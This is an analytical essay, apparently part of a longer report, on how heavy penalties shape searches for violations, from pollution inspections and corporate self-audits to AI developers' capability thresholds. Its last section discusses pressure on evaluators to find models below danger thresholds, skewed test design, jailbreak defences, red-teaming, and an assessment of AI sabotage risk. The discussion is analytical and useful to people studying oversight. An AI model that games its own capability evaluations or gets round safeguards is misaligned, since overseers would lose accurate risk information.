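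Some evidence suggests that officials anticipate how later decision-makers will respond. Salib and Krishnamurthi, as summarised by Huey, note that marijuana prosecutions fell disproportionately compared with other drug prosecutions while public support for criminalizing marijuana dropped from 63% to 32%. They think prosecutors feared that juries would refuse to convict. But prosecutors may simply have changed their own minds along with the public. They were also deciding what to do with evidence police had already found, so the decline doesn't show that police searched less.

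### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The closest field evidence on search comes from a second experiment in Gujarat, by the research team that tested the new system for environmental auditors. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator normally decided which plants to visit, but the team required it to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants that received them improved their compliance only slightly.

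According to the summary that Duflo and colleagues published with their data, the regulator often penalised extreme violators, but the extra inspections had little effect because they were badly targeted. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits that officials chose to make. As the auditor experiment also showed, the regulator used closure orders and power cuts mostly against plants far above the limits. These sanctions stop production, so using them on a plant slightly over the limit would do its owners and workers a lot of harm for a small environmental gain. Most of the extra visits therefore went to plants where a violation was unlikely to lead to a severe sanction, and their managers had little reason to clean up.

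Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the effect of extra inspections from the effect of the regulator losing its choice of which plants to inspect. In the model, the regulator receives a rough signal of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. The researchers used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In the fitted model, half of the plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants expected to be dirtiest may receive ten. Simulations suggest that inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

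J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a research network that runs field experiments, gives the case against letting officials choose which plants to inspect, which is that they may inspect less often than the law prescribes and let some plants pollute without fear of a visit. In Gujarat the benefit of targeting evidently outweighed this risk, although the estimate assumes that the regulator was trying to reduce pollution. The regulator's information was also poor, and Duflo and colleagues find that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An official who rarely visits a plant is unlikely to learn that it has become dirtier.

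The regulator's pattern of inspection is consistent with officials searching where they are willing to act. But penalties stayed the same throughout, so the pattern doesn't show that severity caused it. A regulator might concentrate on the dirtiest plants simply because they do the most harm. A direct test would be to let some inspectors impose a modest fine on moderate polluters and see whether they visited those plants more often. The experiment does show that requiring more inspections achieves little when most of what they find will not lead to a sanction that plants fear.

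### Jurors who don't know the sentence

Several studies of modern courts count against the claim that harsher penalties raise the standard of proof. Siegel and Strulovici discuss Da Silveira's study of violent crimes other than homicide in North Carolina. Among defendants who went to trial, those facing longer sentences were more likely to be found guilty. The study left out the most and least severe cases to compare similar ones.

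Prosecutors could produce this pattern by taking only their strongest serious cases to trial and settling the rest. Siegel and Strulovici reply that settlements would then become more common as sentences rose, which the data appear to contradict. Another study they cite found that a 10-month increase in prison sentences raised the trial rate by 1%. Another possible explanation is that jurors find it worse to acquit a guilty person when the crime is more serious, which in Andreoni's framework can keep the required proof from rising. Police may also gather more evidence, rather than give up, in cases that carry longer sentences.

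The North Carolina data also support a version of the opposite view. According to Huey, Da Silveira estimated that shorter sentences at trial would lower the conviction rate there but persuade more defendants to accept plea bargains, so a larger share of defendants would receive some punishment overall. Lighter penalties would then lead to more sanctions through defendants' choices, without any change in the jury's standard of proof.

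American jurors seldom know what sentence a defendant faces. A federal appeals court affirmed in *United States v. Patrick* (1974) that the jury's job is only to decide guilt or innocence. Only five states let juries choose the sentence in non-capital cases. Even in death penalty cases, most former jurors in one survey greatly underestimated how long a convicted defendant would spend in prison. Jurors who don't know how severe a sentence is can't demand more proof on account of it. At the Old Bailey in the 1820s, by contrast, a juror probably knew which common crimes led to the gallows.

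Judges do know the sentence, and the evidence on them fits Andreoni's prediction better. A study by Lundberg, which Huey reviews, found that judges convict less often when the possible sentence is higher, while juries do not. In federal courts, judges sitting without a jury convicted 55% of defendants, and juries convicted 84%. The legal scholar Andrew Leipold found that the judges' rate had fallen steadily since the late 1980s, and suggested that this was because judges disapproved of the harsher federal sentencing guidelines introduced in 1987. Leipold's comparison took account of the type of crime, but defendants choose whether to have a jury, so the two groups of cases may differ in other ways.

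Prosecutors, inspectors and the officials they report to, like judges, know the penalty when they decide what to do with a file. If severity discourages anyone from acting on evidence, they are more likely than jurors to be affected, and they also decide how much searching gets done.

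## When do organisations avoid looking for their own violations?

A company that searches its own records knows what a finding may cost and, unlike an inspector or a judge, would have to pay it. Under US law, a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, even when they break company rules. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that this liability can discourage the company from looking for those crimes. Looking lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some employees, who become more likely to get caught, but raises them by exposing the misconduct that happens anyway.

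Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an employee commits a violation and a 20% chance that the authorities detect it. With a fine of 100, the company expects to pay 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2. If the company monitors its staff, the chance of a violation falls to 8%, but the chance that the authorities learn of it rises to 50%. The expected fine is then 0.08 × 0.50 × 100 = 4, so the company does not monitor, even if monitoring is free.

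Raising the fine to 1,000 further discourages the organisation from looking, because looking then raises its expected fine from 20 to 40. Looking lowers the expected fine only if it cuts the chance of a violation by a larger factor than it raises the chance of detection. Here it raises the chance of detection by a factor of 2.5, so it would have to cut the chance of a violation from 10% to below 4%.

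The authorities could instead impose smaller fines on companies that look for their own violations. In the example, that fine has to fall by more than half, to below 50, because 0.08 × 0.50 × 50 is exactly 2. If monitoring costs 1, the fine has to fall below 25.

### How findings reach the authorities

The calculation assumes that what the company finds tends to become known outside the company. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives several reasons to expect this. Prosecutors can subpoena company records, companies can't invoke the right against self-incrimination, and some laws pay employees who report wrongdoing. In a case against the securities firm Princeton Newport, the government relied on the firm's trading records and its tapes of traders' phone calls.

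Companies sometimes regret reporting their own violations. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company discovered during a costly review of its Colorado brewery that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors told the state, which would otherwise never have known about the violation, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines.

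Heavier fines can encourage a company to monitor itself even when monitoring makes its violations more likely to be detected. Arlen and Kraakman consider monitoring that cuts the number of violations from five to two and raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in three. The company's expected liability falls from one full fine to two-thirds of one, so a heavy enough fine will persuade it to monitor. But it saves only a third of a fine by preventing three violations. If the fine is three times the harm from a violation, a company that monitors pays on average for the harm it does, and preventing three violations saves it only as much as the harm from one. The fine would have to be nine times the harm to give the company the full incentive to monitor, and the company would then pay on average three times the harm from each remaining violation.

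Fines also steer companies towards some precautions and away from others. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing, which makes detection more likely, from prevention, which makes misconduct harder or less profitable without affecting detection. A drug company that faces heavy fines when its painkillers are stolen has good reason to lock its warehouse and screen new employees, but it may have no reason to audit the stock afterwards.

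For monitoring to deter violations, employees must also believe it is happening. Suppose five employees will commit a violation if they think nobody is monitoring, and three if they think the company is. One in five violations is detected without monitoring, and one in two with it. If the company announces a monitoring programme and employees believe it, running the programme costs the company an expected 1.5 fines plus the cost of the work, while not running it costs 0.6 of a fine. The company therefore does better by announcing the programme and not running it. Employees can work this out, so the announcement may not deter them. This is the commitment problem from the inspection game, with the company as the inspector.

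### Charging less to companies that look

Suppose each violation in the opening example does harm worth 20. The average fine per violation equals this harm if the fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%, or if the fine is 40 and the chance is 50%. If the authority charges 100 to companies that did not look for violations and 40 to those that did, looking lowers a company's expected fine from 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2 to 0.08 × 0.50 × 40 = 1.6. Looking also cuts the chance of a violation from 10% to 8%, which prevents expected harm of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. The company saves the same amount in fines, so it will look exactly when doing so is worth the cost to society.

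Pfaff and Sanchirico use a rule of this kind as their benchmark, but they think a regulator will rarely know how hard a company looked. They suggest inferring this from how the violation came to light. An internal audit leaves documents, so if a case rests on the company's own documents, the company probably looked.

In their example, a company that has investigated faces a 30% chance of detection, and 70% of detected cases involve a revealing document. A company that hasn't investigated faces a 15% chance, and 20% of detected cases involve such a document. The regulator charges eight times the harm when it finds no document and a much smaller fine when it does. The paper gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but this appears to be a slip, since the sums work only with one and one-third times the harm. The company that investigated expects to pay 0.21 × 4/3 + 0.09 × 8 = 1 times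 the harm, and the one that didn't expects to pay 0.03 × 4/3 + 0.12 × 8 = 1 times the harm, so investigating no longer raises the expected fine. The scheme depends on reliable estimates of all these probabilities, and on companies being able to pay eight times the harm they cause.

### Discounts for reporting

A regulator can more easily see whether a company reported a violation than whether it looked for one. In a 1994 model by Kaplow and Shavell, the authority charges people who report themselves about as much as they could expect to pay if they kept quiet. People then report, which saves the authority the cost of finding them, and those who dislike risk are better off paying a known fine than risking a larger one. But Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that everyone in the model already knows what they have done, without having to investigate.

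That difference affects whether a company searches. Suppose that the company in the opening example finds every violation when it looks. Once it has found one, it faces a 50% chance of a fine of 100 if it keeps quiet, so a reduced fine of just under 50 is enough to make it report. However, a company that looks and reports everything pays just under 4 on average (0.08 × 50), compared with 2 if it never looks. The discount therefore encourages companies to report violations they already know about, but gives them no reason to search.

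Looking for violations saves the company money only if the fine for a reported violation is below 25. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose setting that fine equal to the harm, which is 20 here, and keeping the fine of 100 for violations that the authority finds itself. The company then expects to pay 1.6 if it looks and 2 if it doesn't, just as it would if the authority could observe the search.

Pfaff and Sanchirico are wary of their solution because companies may report selectively. A company might disclose minor violations, hoping that the regulator will leave it alone and miss the serious ones. It might even invent a moderate violation to distract from a worse one that it suspects but has not investigated. Reporting also saves less public money than it seems to, because the regulator must still be able to inspect the companies that stay silent.

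### A duty to look

Arlen and Kraakman prefer to encourage monitoring through a legal duty. In the simplest version, a company that monitors to the legal standard pays nothing for violations that still occur, while a company that doesn't pays the full fine. In the opening example, not looking still costs 2 on average, while looking costs only the monitoring. Under this rule, a heavier fine increases search because only companies that failed to look pay it.

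A duty to monitor also helps convince employees that the company will monitor them, because the company escapes liability only if it does. Courts can usually check this afterwards, for instance by comparing a brokerage's library of tapes with its telephone records.

When a company is liable only if it monitored too little, a court has to decide how much monitoring is enough. Companies monitor too little if the court sets the standard too low and too much if it sets it too high. Companies that can't predict the standard may monitor too much or too little even when courts are right on average. A company that has met the standard also pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has less reason to prevent violations in other ways or to cut back a dangerous line of business.

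Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend combining the two kinds of liability. Every company would pay a fine based on the harm, and a company that neglected its duties to monitor, investigate and report would pay a much larger one. The US Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, in force since 1991, have a similar structure, with lower penalties for companies that carried out certain compliance duties. Arlen and Kraakman think the Guidelines still give companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report.

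Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest another way to penalise not looking, which they call inverse negligence. The regulator charges an extra fine when it finds a violation that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. This reverses the usual approach in criminal law, which punishes people more for knowingly leaving a violation alone and so makes ignorance safer. The regulator needs to know roughly how much each kind of violation costs to fix, but not whether the company looked for it.

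### Keeping the results secret

Many American states have instead tried to keep audit results confidential. Oregon passed the first law protecting environmental audits in 1993, and *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) lists 26 states with such laws by August 2001. Most of these laws combined a privilege, which keeps audit documents out of court, with some immunity from penalties for violations that a company reports and corrects.

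If a privilege worked perfectly, the company in the example could look for violations without raising the chance of detection above 20%. Its expected fine would fall from 2 to 0.08 × 0.20 × 100 = 1.6. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that it would work so well, because the privilege also protects employees who broke the rules and so gives them less to fear from an audit. If the chance of a violation therefore stays at 10%, looking does not reduce the company's expected fine.

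Detection also stays rare, so fines have to stay high for the few organisations that are caught, and some of them can't pay. Among organisations with federal convictions between 1984 and 1990, 35.7% could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done. Alternatively, prosecutors could be allowed to use audit results against employees but not against the company. Arlen and Kraakman think few companies would trust the authorities to ignore the results when dealing with the company itself.

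The table compares the remedies, using the example's figures and leaving out the cost of monitoring.

| Rule | Expected fine without looking | Expected fine with looking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 100 for everyone | 2 | 4 |
| Fine of 40 for companies that looked | 2 | 1.6 |
| Fine of 50 for reported violations | 2 | 4 |
| Fine of 20 for reported violations | 2 | 1.6 |
| No fine for companies that met a duty to look | 2 | 0 |
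| Perfect privilege for audit results | 2 | 1.6 |

Doubling all the fines doubles every number in the table, so heavier penalties increase whatever gain or loss an organisation already expects from looking for its own violations.

### Evidence gathered before anything goes wrong

Companies also search when they test a product before selling it. In 2019 a California court ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with lead paint from the decades before the 1978 ban, on the grounds that paint makers knew or should have known it was dangerous. In *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, Poggi and Strulovici (2020) ask how an authority should set such penalties if it wants companies to investigate before launch. In their model, the authority can impose a penalty only after a product has caused damage, and the penalty is capped below the full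 harm. At that point the authority can see how strong the company's evidence of safety was at launch.

Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Selling it earns $10 million, a dangerous product does $100 million of harm, and the penalty can't exceed $20 million. Each test costs $0.8 million, detects 80% of dangerous products and never raises a false alarm. A company that launches without testing expects to make $4 million after penalties. One test raises that to $5.6 million. A second test, run only if the first finds nothing, lowers it to about $5.5 million, so the company tests only once.

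Stopping after one test is bad for everyone else. Of every 100 such products, 6 are dangerous but pass one test, and only about 1 is dangerous but passes two. If society gains the same $10 million from a launch as the company does, the second test is worth about $3.7 million to society after costs. Poggi and Strulovici prove that the highest flat penalty always leads to too little testing when the harm is large enough relative to the penalty cap.

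The proposed remedy is a penalty that falls as the evidence of safety gets stronger. In the example, the company will run the second test if the penalty is $20 million after one clean test and less than about $9.3 million after two. The reduction has to be large because the company will rarely need it. The model also allows negative penalties, in which the authority pays a company that did harm after unusually careful testing, but a court could hardly defend such a payment in public.

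Companies that think their product is riskier gather more evidence before launch, because a test has no value to a company whose product is safe. A confident company may not test at all. If the company in the example put the risk at 5%, the first test would on average save it only $0.4 million, half the test's cost, while preventing about $4 million of harm. An AI developer deciding whether to test its own model before release faces a similar choice, and the results may also become evidence in a lawsuit.

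### Reporting only the good news

In Poggi and Strulovici's model, the authority sees the true state of the company's evidence after an accident. A company that can withhold results can also test more and show only the favourable ones. In *When to Request Evidence?*, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026) study an agent who wants approval whatever the facts are. The agent can't falsify a test result but can test without being asked and withhold what it finds.

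In the model, the facts may change between two dates, and the authority decides at the later one. If testing has a moderate cost for both sides and the authority ignores the agent's motives, its best plan is to request a test at the later date only if it has received no result by then. The agent may then do best to test early, without being asked. If the result is good, the agent reports it and avoids the later test. If the result is bad, the agent says nothing, and the authority can't tell whether the agent has tested.

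When the agent would gain by hiding test results, the authority does best to ask for a new test after good news or silence, but not after bad news. The agent then has no reason to hide results, but the authority pays for more tests than it would need if the agent were disinterested.

Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez were motivated by the example of liver transplants. Sicker patients get priority in the United States, and transplant centres must update patients' severity scores at set intervals but may do so sooner. The centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and often wait until the deadline to report other changes. A regulator that receives a clean self-audit it never asked for is in much the same position as the body that allocates livers, and has reason to check again.

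### What happened when the EPA offered discounts

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for self-reported violations since December 1995. Its fines have one part for what the company gained by breaking the rule and another for the gravity of the violation. Under the 2000 version of the policy, the agency waives the gravity part if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, reported it within 21 days, corrected it within 60 days and acted to prevent a repeat. If the company met the other conditions but found the violation some other way, the agency cuts the gravity part by 75%. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm.

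A company that reports its own violation avoids the gravity fine but still owes whatever it gained, so reporting is a much better deal for some violations than for others. Suppose a plant saved $1 million by not installing a filter and faces a $200,000 gravity fine. If its audit has raised the chance of detection to 50%, keeping quiet costs $600,000 on average and reporting costs $1 million. At the same chance of detection, a late form that saved the plant $1,000 and carries a $20,000 gravity fine costs $10,500 on average to keep quiet about and $1,000 to report.

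The reports the EPA received fit this pattern. The EPA announced that by October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 cases under the policy, containing about 3,400 violations, with cases the EPA brought through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

| Kind of violation | Ordinary enforcement | Self-reported |
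|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 17.0% | 91.5% |
| Other, including emissions | 83.0% | 8.5% |

The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations, all failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. Three large cases made up 1,493 of the self-reported violations, so the percentages depend heavily on a few companies. A missing report can also matter more than a small leak if it concerns a large store of dangerous chemicals. To allow for this, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the EPA's proposed fines before any discount, which also indicated that the self-reported violations were less serious.

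These figures describe what companies reported, which may differ from what they looked for or found. Some may have audited their paperwork but not their emissions. Others may have found illegal emissions and fixed them without reporting them, which would be good for the environment but would not appear in the data. The exclusion for serious harm must also have kept some violations out of the data.

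Even so, nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007). Some of these violations were more serious than late forms, such as sending hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failing to install required pollution controls. Toffel and Short's earlier research found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the EPA had recently inspected or prosecuted them, or had singled out their industry for closer attention. Not every study of the policy finds this link. If it is real, the discount works partly because companies expect an inspector to find the violation anyway, which makes looking for violations less risky.

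Toffel and Short studied enforcement of the Clean Air Act and found that regulators scrutinised facilities less after the facilities reported a violation, especially facilities with good past records. The policy had not promised this apparent benefit of reporting. The facilities' compliance records also improved, but inspectors may have been more lenient with companies that had cooperated, which would improve their records without any change at the plant.

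Measuring pollution is a better test. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals after reporting themselves, but only if they had clean past records. For these facilities, the regulators' lighter scrutiny looks justified. A badly run plant may, as Pfaff and Sanchirico warned, report a minor violation to improve its reputation. None of these comparisons is randomised, and a plant that reports itself may have been about to clean up anyway.

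According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the yearly number of companies reporting themselves under the policy rose until 2002, fell sharply in 2003, peaked in 2005 and then fell sharply again. The EPA acknowledged that many of the reports concerned minor paperwork. In August 2008 it added incentives for companies to audit facilities they had recently bought. A new owner has less to fear from an audit because it can blame the previous owner for much of what it finds.

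In fiscal year 2025, the EPA received and processed 538 self-disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering violations at 957 facilities. That is about twice the yearly average for 1997 to 2003, although the older count may not include the same kinds of cases. The agency's summary does not break the violations down by seriousness, so it can't show whether companies now report more emissions.

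The incentive to report may also be weakening. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* describes a policy from early December 2025 under which staff are to put compliance first when handling possible violations. If this means fewer or smaller fines for companies that stay silent, the discount for reporting will be worth less.

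## How have AI developers' safety thresholds affected what their testers look for?

Companies that develop AI models also audit themselves, and several have promised in advance to accept a penalty for what they find. The promise usually concerns a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards and hold the model back until it has done so. Anthropic published the first "if-then" policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

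An AI developer with a safety threshold writes the rule, runs the tests, interprets the results and carries out the penalty. Safety thresholds are therefore useful for studying how a heavy penalty affects a search. But most of the inside evidence comes from Anthropic, which has said far more than its competitors about how its rule worked in practice.

### A rule that rewarded testing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for comprehensive testing when a model's effective compute (a measure that combines training computation with better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements in how people use a model. Testers then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, even with its safety training removed and with the resources a realistic attacker would have. If they couldn't, the company would treat the model as having reached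 the threshold.

If a model crossed the first line, Anthropic would have to adopt safeguards called ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3"), which protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Anthropic would also test the model again to confirm that it didn't need the next level of safeguards. If the company couldn't protect a model adequately, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, and pause training any model at least as capable.

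Arlen showed that under ordinary corporate liability, a company can lower its expected fines by not looking. Under Anthropic's rule, a company without evidence had to bear the cost of safeguards. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and the company must spend $10 million on safeguards unless it can get that chance below 10%. A test as reliable as the tax examiner's check in the first section has an 80% chance of finding nothing, which would lower the chance that the model has crossed the threshold to 5% and save the $10 million. The test is therefore worth $8 million to the company, and it would be worth more if the safeguards cost more.

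This company still has a stake in the result, since it gains only from a clean one. If it could design the test as freely as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, it would clear about 89 of every 100 such models, including about 9 dangerous ones, whereas the honest test would clear 80, including 4 dangerous ones. Version 2.2 guarded against this by setting out how hard testers had to try to draw out a model's abilities, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decided whether the testers had tried hard enough.

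The thresholds also led testers to focus on particular dangers. Version 2.2 had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, and kept cyberattacks on a list of abilities to watch. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 added sabotage by the model itself and dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks without explanation. Anthropic nonetheless continued to run cyberattack evaluations in 2026.

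### Acting before the evidence was in

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices with chemical or biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had started to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, but that passing them didn't establish that the risk was high either.

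Anthropic then looked for stronger evidence by supporting an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people carry out real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. More than nine months after the safeguards came in, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

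The rule itself gave Anthropic little reason to run the trial. Suppose the chance that the model has crossed the threshold has risen to 50%. The quick test from the example would now move that chance to either 94% or 17%. Both are above 10%, so the safeguards would stay whatever the result, and the evidence would have no value. A clean result could lift the safeguards only if the trial were much more sensitive.

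Anthropic had also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act, and it acknowledges that its own uncertainty made for a weak case. The policy required the follow-up assessment for the next threshold, where a finding could still change the response. Anthropic therefore kept searching after acting on weak evidence, although a company that cared only about complying with the rule might well have stopped.

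An approaching threshold can prompt a search too. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practised for possible future obligations by assessing the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act against human interests in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible, and published the report with an internal and an outside review.

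### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, which dropped the implied promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change at length. He had worked on the original idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, before joining Anthropic in 2025.

Karnofsky's main concern was the next two thresholds. A model would cross one if it could substantially help a moderately funded state programme to develop weapons, and the other if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. People understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers once a model crossed either threshold. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without a pause, which might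 last years, or something equivalent. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

Declaring that a model had crossed either line could therefore have done the company enormous damage. Karnofsky also thought it would do the public little good, because competitors would carry on. This created heavy pressure to find that the models lacked the capabilities in question, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but he thought it distorted the company's risk assessment.

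The pressure mattered more because of what Karnofsky calls a "grey zone", in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Karnofsky had once imagined a single line that models would cross early enough for companies to prevent harm and late enough for a public alarm to be persuasive. The biological case suggested that the zone might be very wide and companies might be in it for a long time. A company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm, and its competitors would probably benefit.

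The formula for a juror's standard of proof shows why a company might accept safeguards on weak evidence but resist a pause. Suppose safeguards do 90 units of good if the model is dangerous and waste 10 if it is safe. The company should then add them when the probability of danger is above 10/(90 + 10), or 10%. Suppose a pause does only 10 units of good if the model is dangerous, because other companies keep going, and wastes 90 if it is safe. The company should then pause only when the probability of danger is above 90%. A 50% probability would justify the safeguards but fall far short of justifying the pause, yet under version 2.2, failing to rule out the danger triggered both.

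Better evidence would help a company in this position only up to a point. Karnofsky doubted that a company should pause unilaterally when it first came to believe its own models were dangerous. In this, Karnofsky resembles Kahan's reluctant officials more than Andreoni's doubtful jurors. Karnofsky thought a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but had little confidence that anyone could specify them in advance.

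This testimony comes from someone who designed the replacement policy. It describes pressure on people's judgement but doesn't identify a test that Anthropic skipped or softened. Still, a senior employee has little to gain from telling the public that the company's risk assessments were under strain. Williams and Freund agree, and describe the old policy as giving Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

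### The consequence that worked

Karnofsky's defence also contains the best evidence for binding consequences. He believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) without something very like the old policy. Researchers worked on Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, largely because the policy had created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Busy teams across the company also had to build the classifiers into products, keep them fast and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. A published requirement gave all these teams the same goal.

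Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also made finding weaknesses part of testers' job. Anthropic could release a model above the first threshold only after red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system with permission, had shown that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. A tester who found a way through therefore held up the release, and everyone involved knew in advance what would count as a fix.

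The two cases seem to differ in whether Anthropic could meet the demand. Protection against jailbreaks was difficult but achievable, and Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Protection against state-backed thieves was not achievable, and Karnofsky says that work towards it lacked the same urgency. The company had to choose between long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort and gradual improvements that would not meet the demand.

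Karnofsky doubts that the threat of a pause motivated people even in the successful case. He thinks most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders would be annoyed and embarrassed to miss it. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards had a similar effect. When the company considered changing a safeguard or granting an exemption, people often pointed out that it would have to explain the change in the next update, which discouraged changes that increased the risk. If that is right, a consequence doesn't have to be severe to make a company work hard, as long as it's certain and visible.

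The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was probably a reasonable bet but worries that it took effort away from many small, unglamorous security improvements.

### What the policy requires now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of what competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

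| Finding | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help novices to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, or withdrawal | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| The model could help expert teams to make new ones | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to define | ASL-3 safeguards on a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
| The model could automate AI research | At least ASL-4 security, and a case that the risks are acceptable | Security research, monitoring of internal AI work, and reports with outside review |

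Stronger protection in the lower two rows is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they have all made a strong case that their own models are safe. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are. The policy says the company will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Karnofsky expected this to make honesty easier, because the reports' authors no longer have to reach a particular conclusion to avoid a disaster for the company.

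Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, because giving up the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that admits to a high risk and justifies the release anyway won't attract the same attention. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest commitments it could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

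Williams and Freund became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused, but it believed it would then lose its influence on safety. It could also have kept the promise and then used an escape clause that already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was advancing without equivalent safeguards. Using the clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little to the existing danger, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better for the company to be open that it was unlikely to keep its promise.

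The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he argues that nothing in the new version is really a commitment. He also relays another critic's point that if a company doesn't trust itself to measure capabilities accurately when a pause depends on the result, that is a reason to doubt self-regulation altogether. The objection is fair, since the pressure Karnofsky describes is at least as strong a reason to have someone else run the tests as it is to lighten the penalty.

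Mowshowitz's later post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic who had listed the lost commitment among Anthropic's failings. Amodei's list of costly decisions included very aggressive filtering of biological content and delaying Mythos, one of the company's models. Anthropic can evidently hold something back without having promised to, though outsiders can't tell in advance when it will.

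Lighter consequences also have drawbacks. Before Anthropic changed its policy, Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* warned that every alarming test result that leads to no action makes the next one easier to ignore. Critics of regulation can point to earlier warnings about models that caused no great harm. Leicht also describes an incentive opposite to Karnofsky's. Alarming results attract press coverage and help developers advertise how capable their models are. If such results don't trigger a pause, a company may be happy for its testers to find something frightening, and less interested in the duller question of how often the model would actually do it.

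### High, critical and alert levels

OpenAI and Google DeepMind grade their findings differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each type of danger. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

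OpenAI starts with automated tests, on which certain scores suggest that a model may have crossed a level. An internal advisory group can then decide whether the model has crossed it or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or work with outside experts. In the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High as a precaution.

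Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets an alert threshold below each "critical capability level". When a model's test scores reach the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

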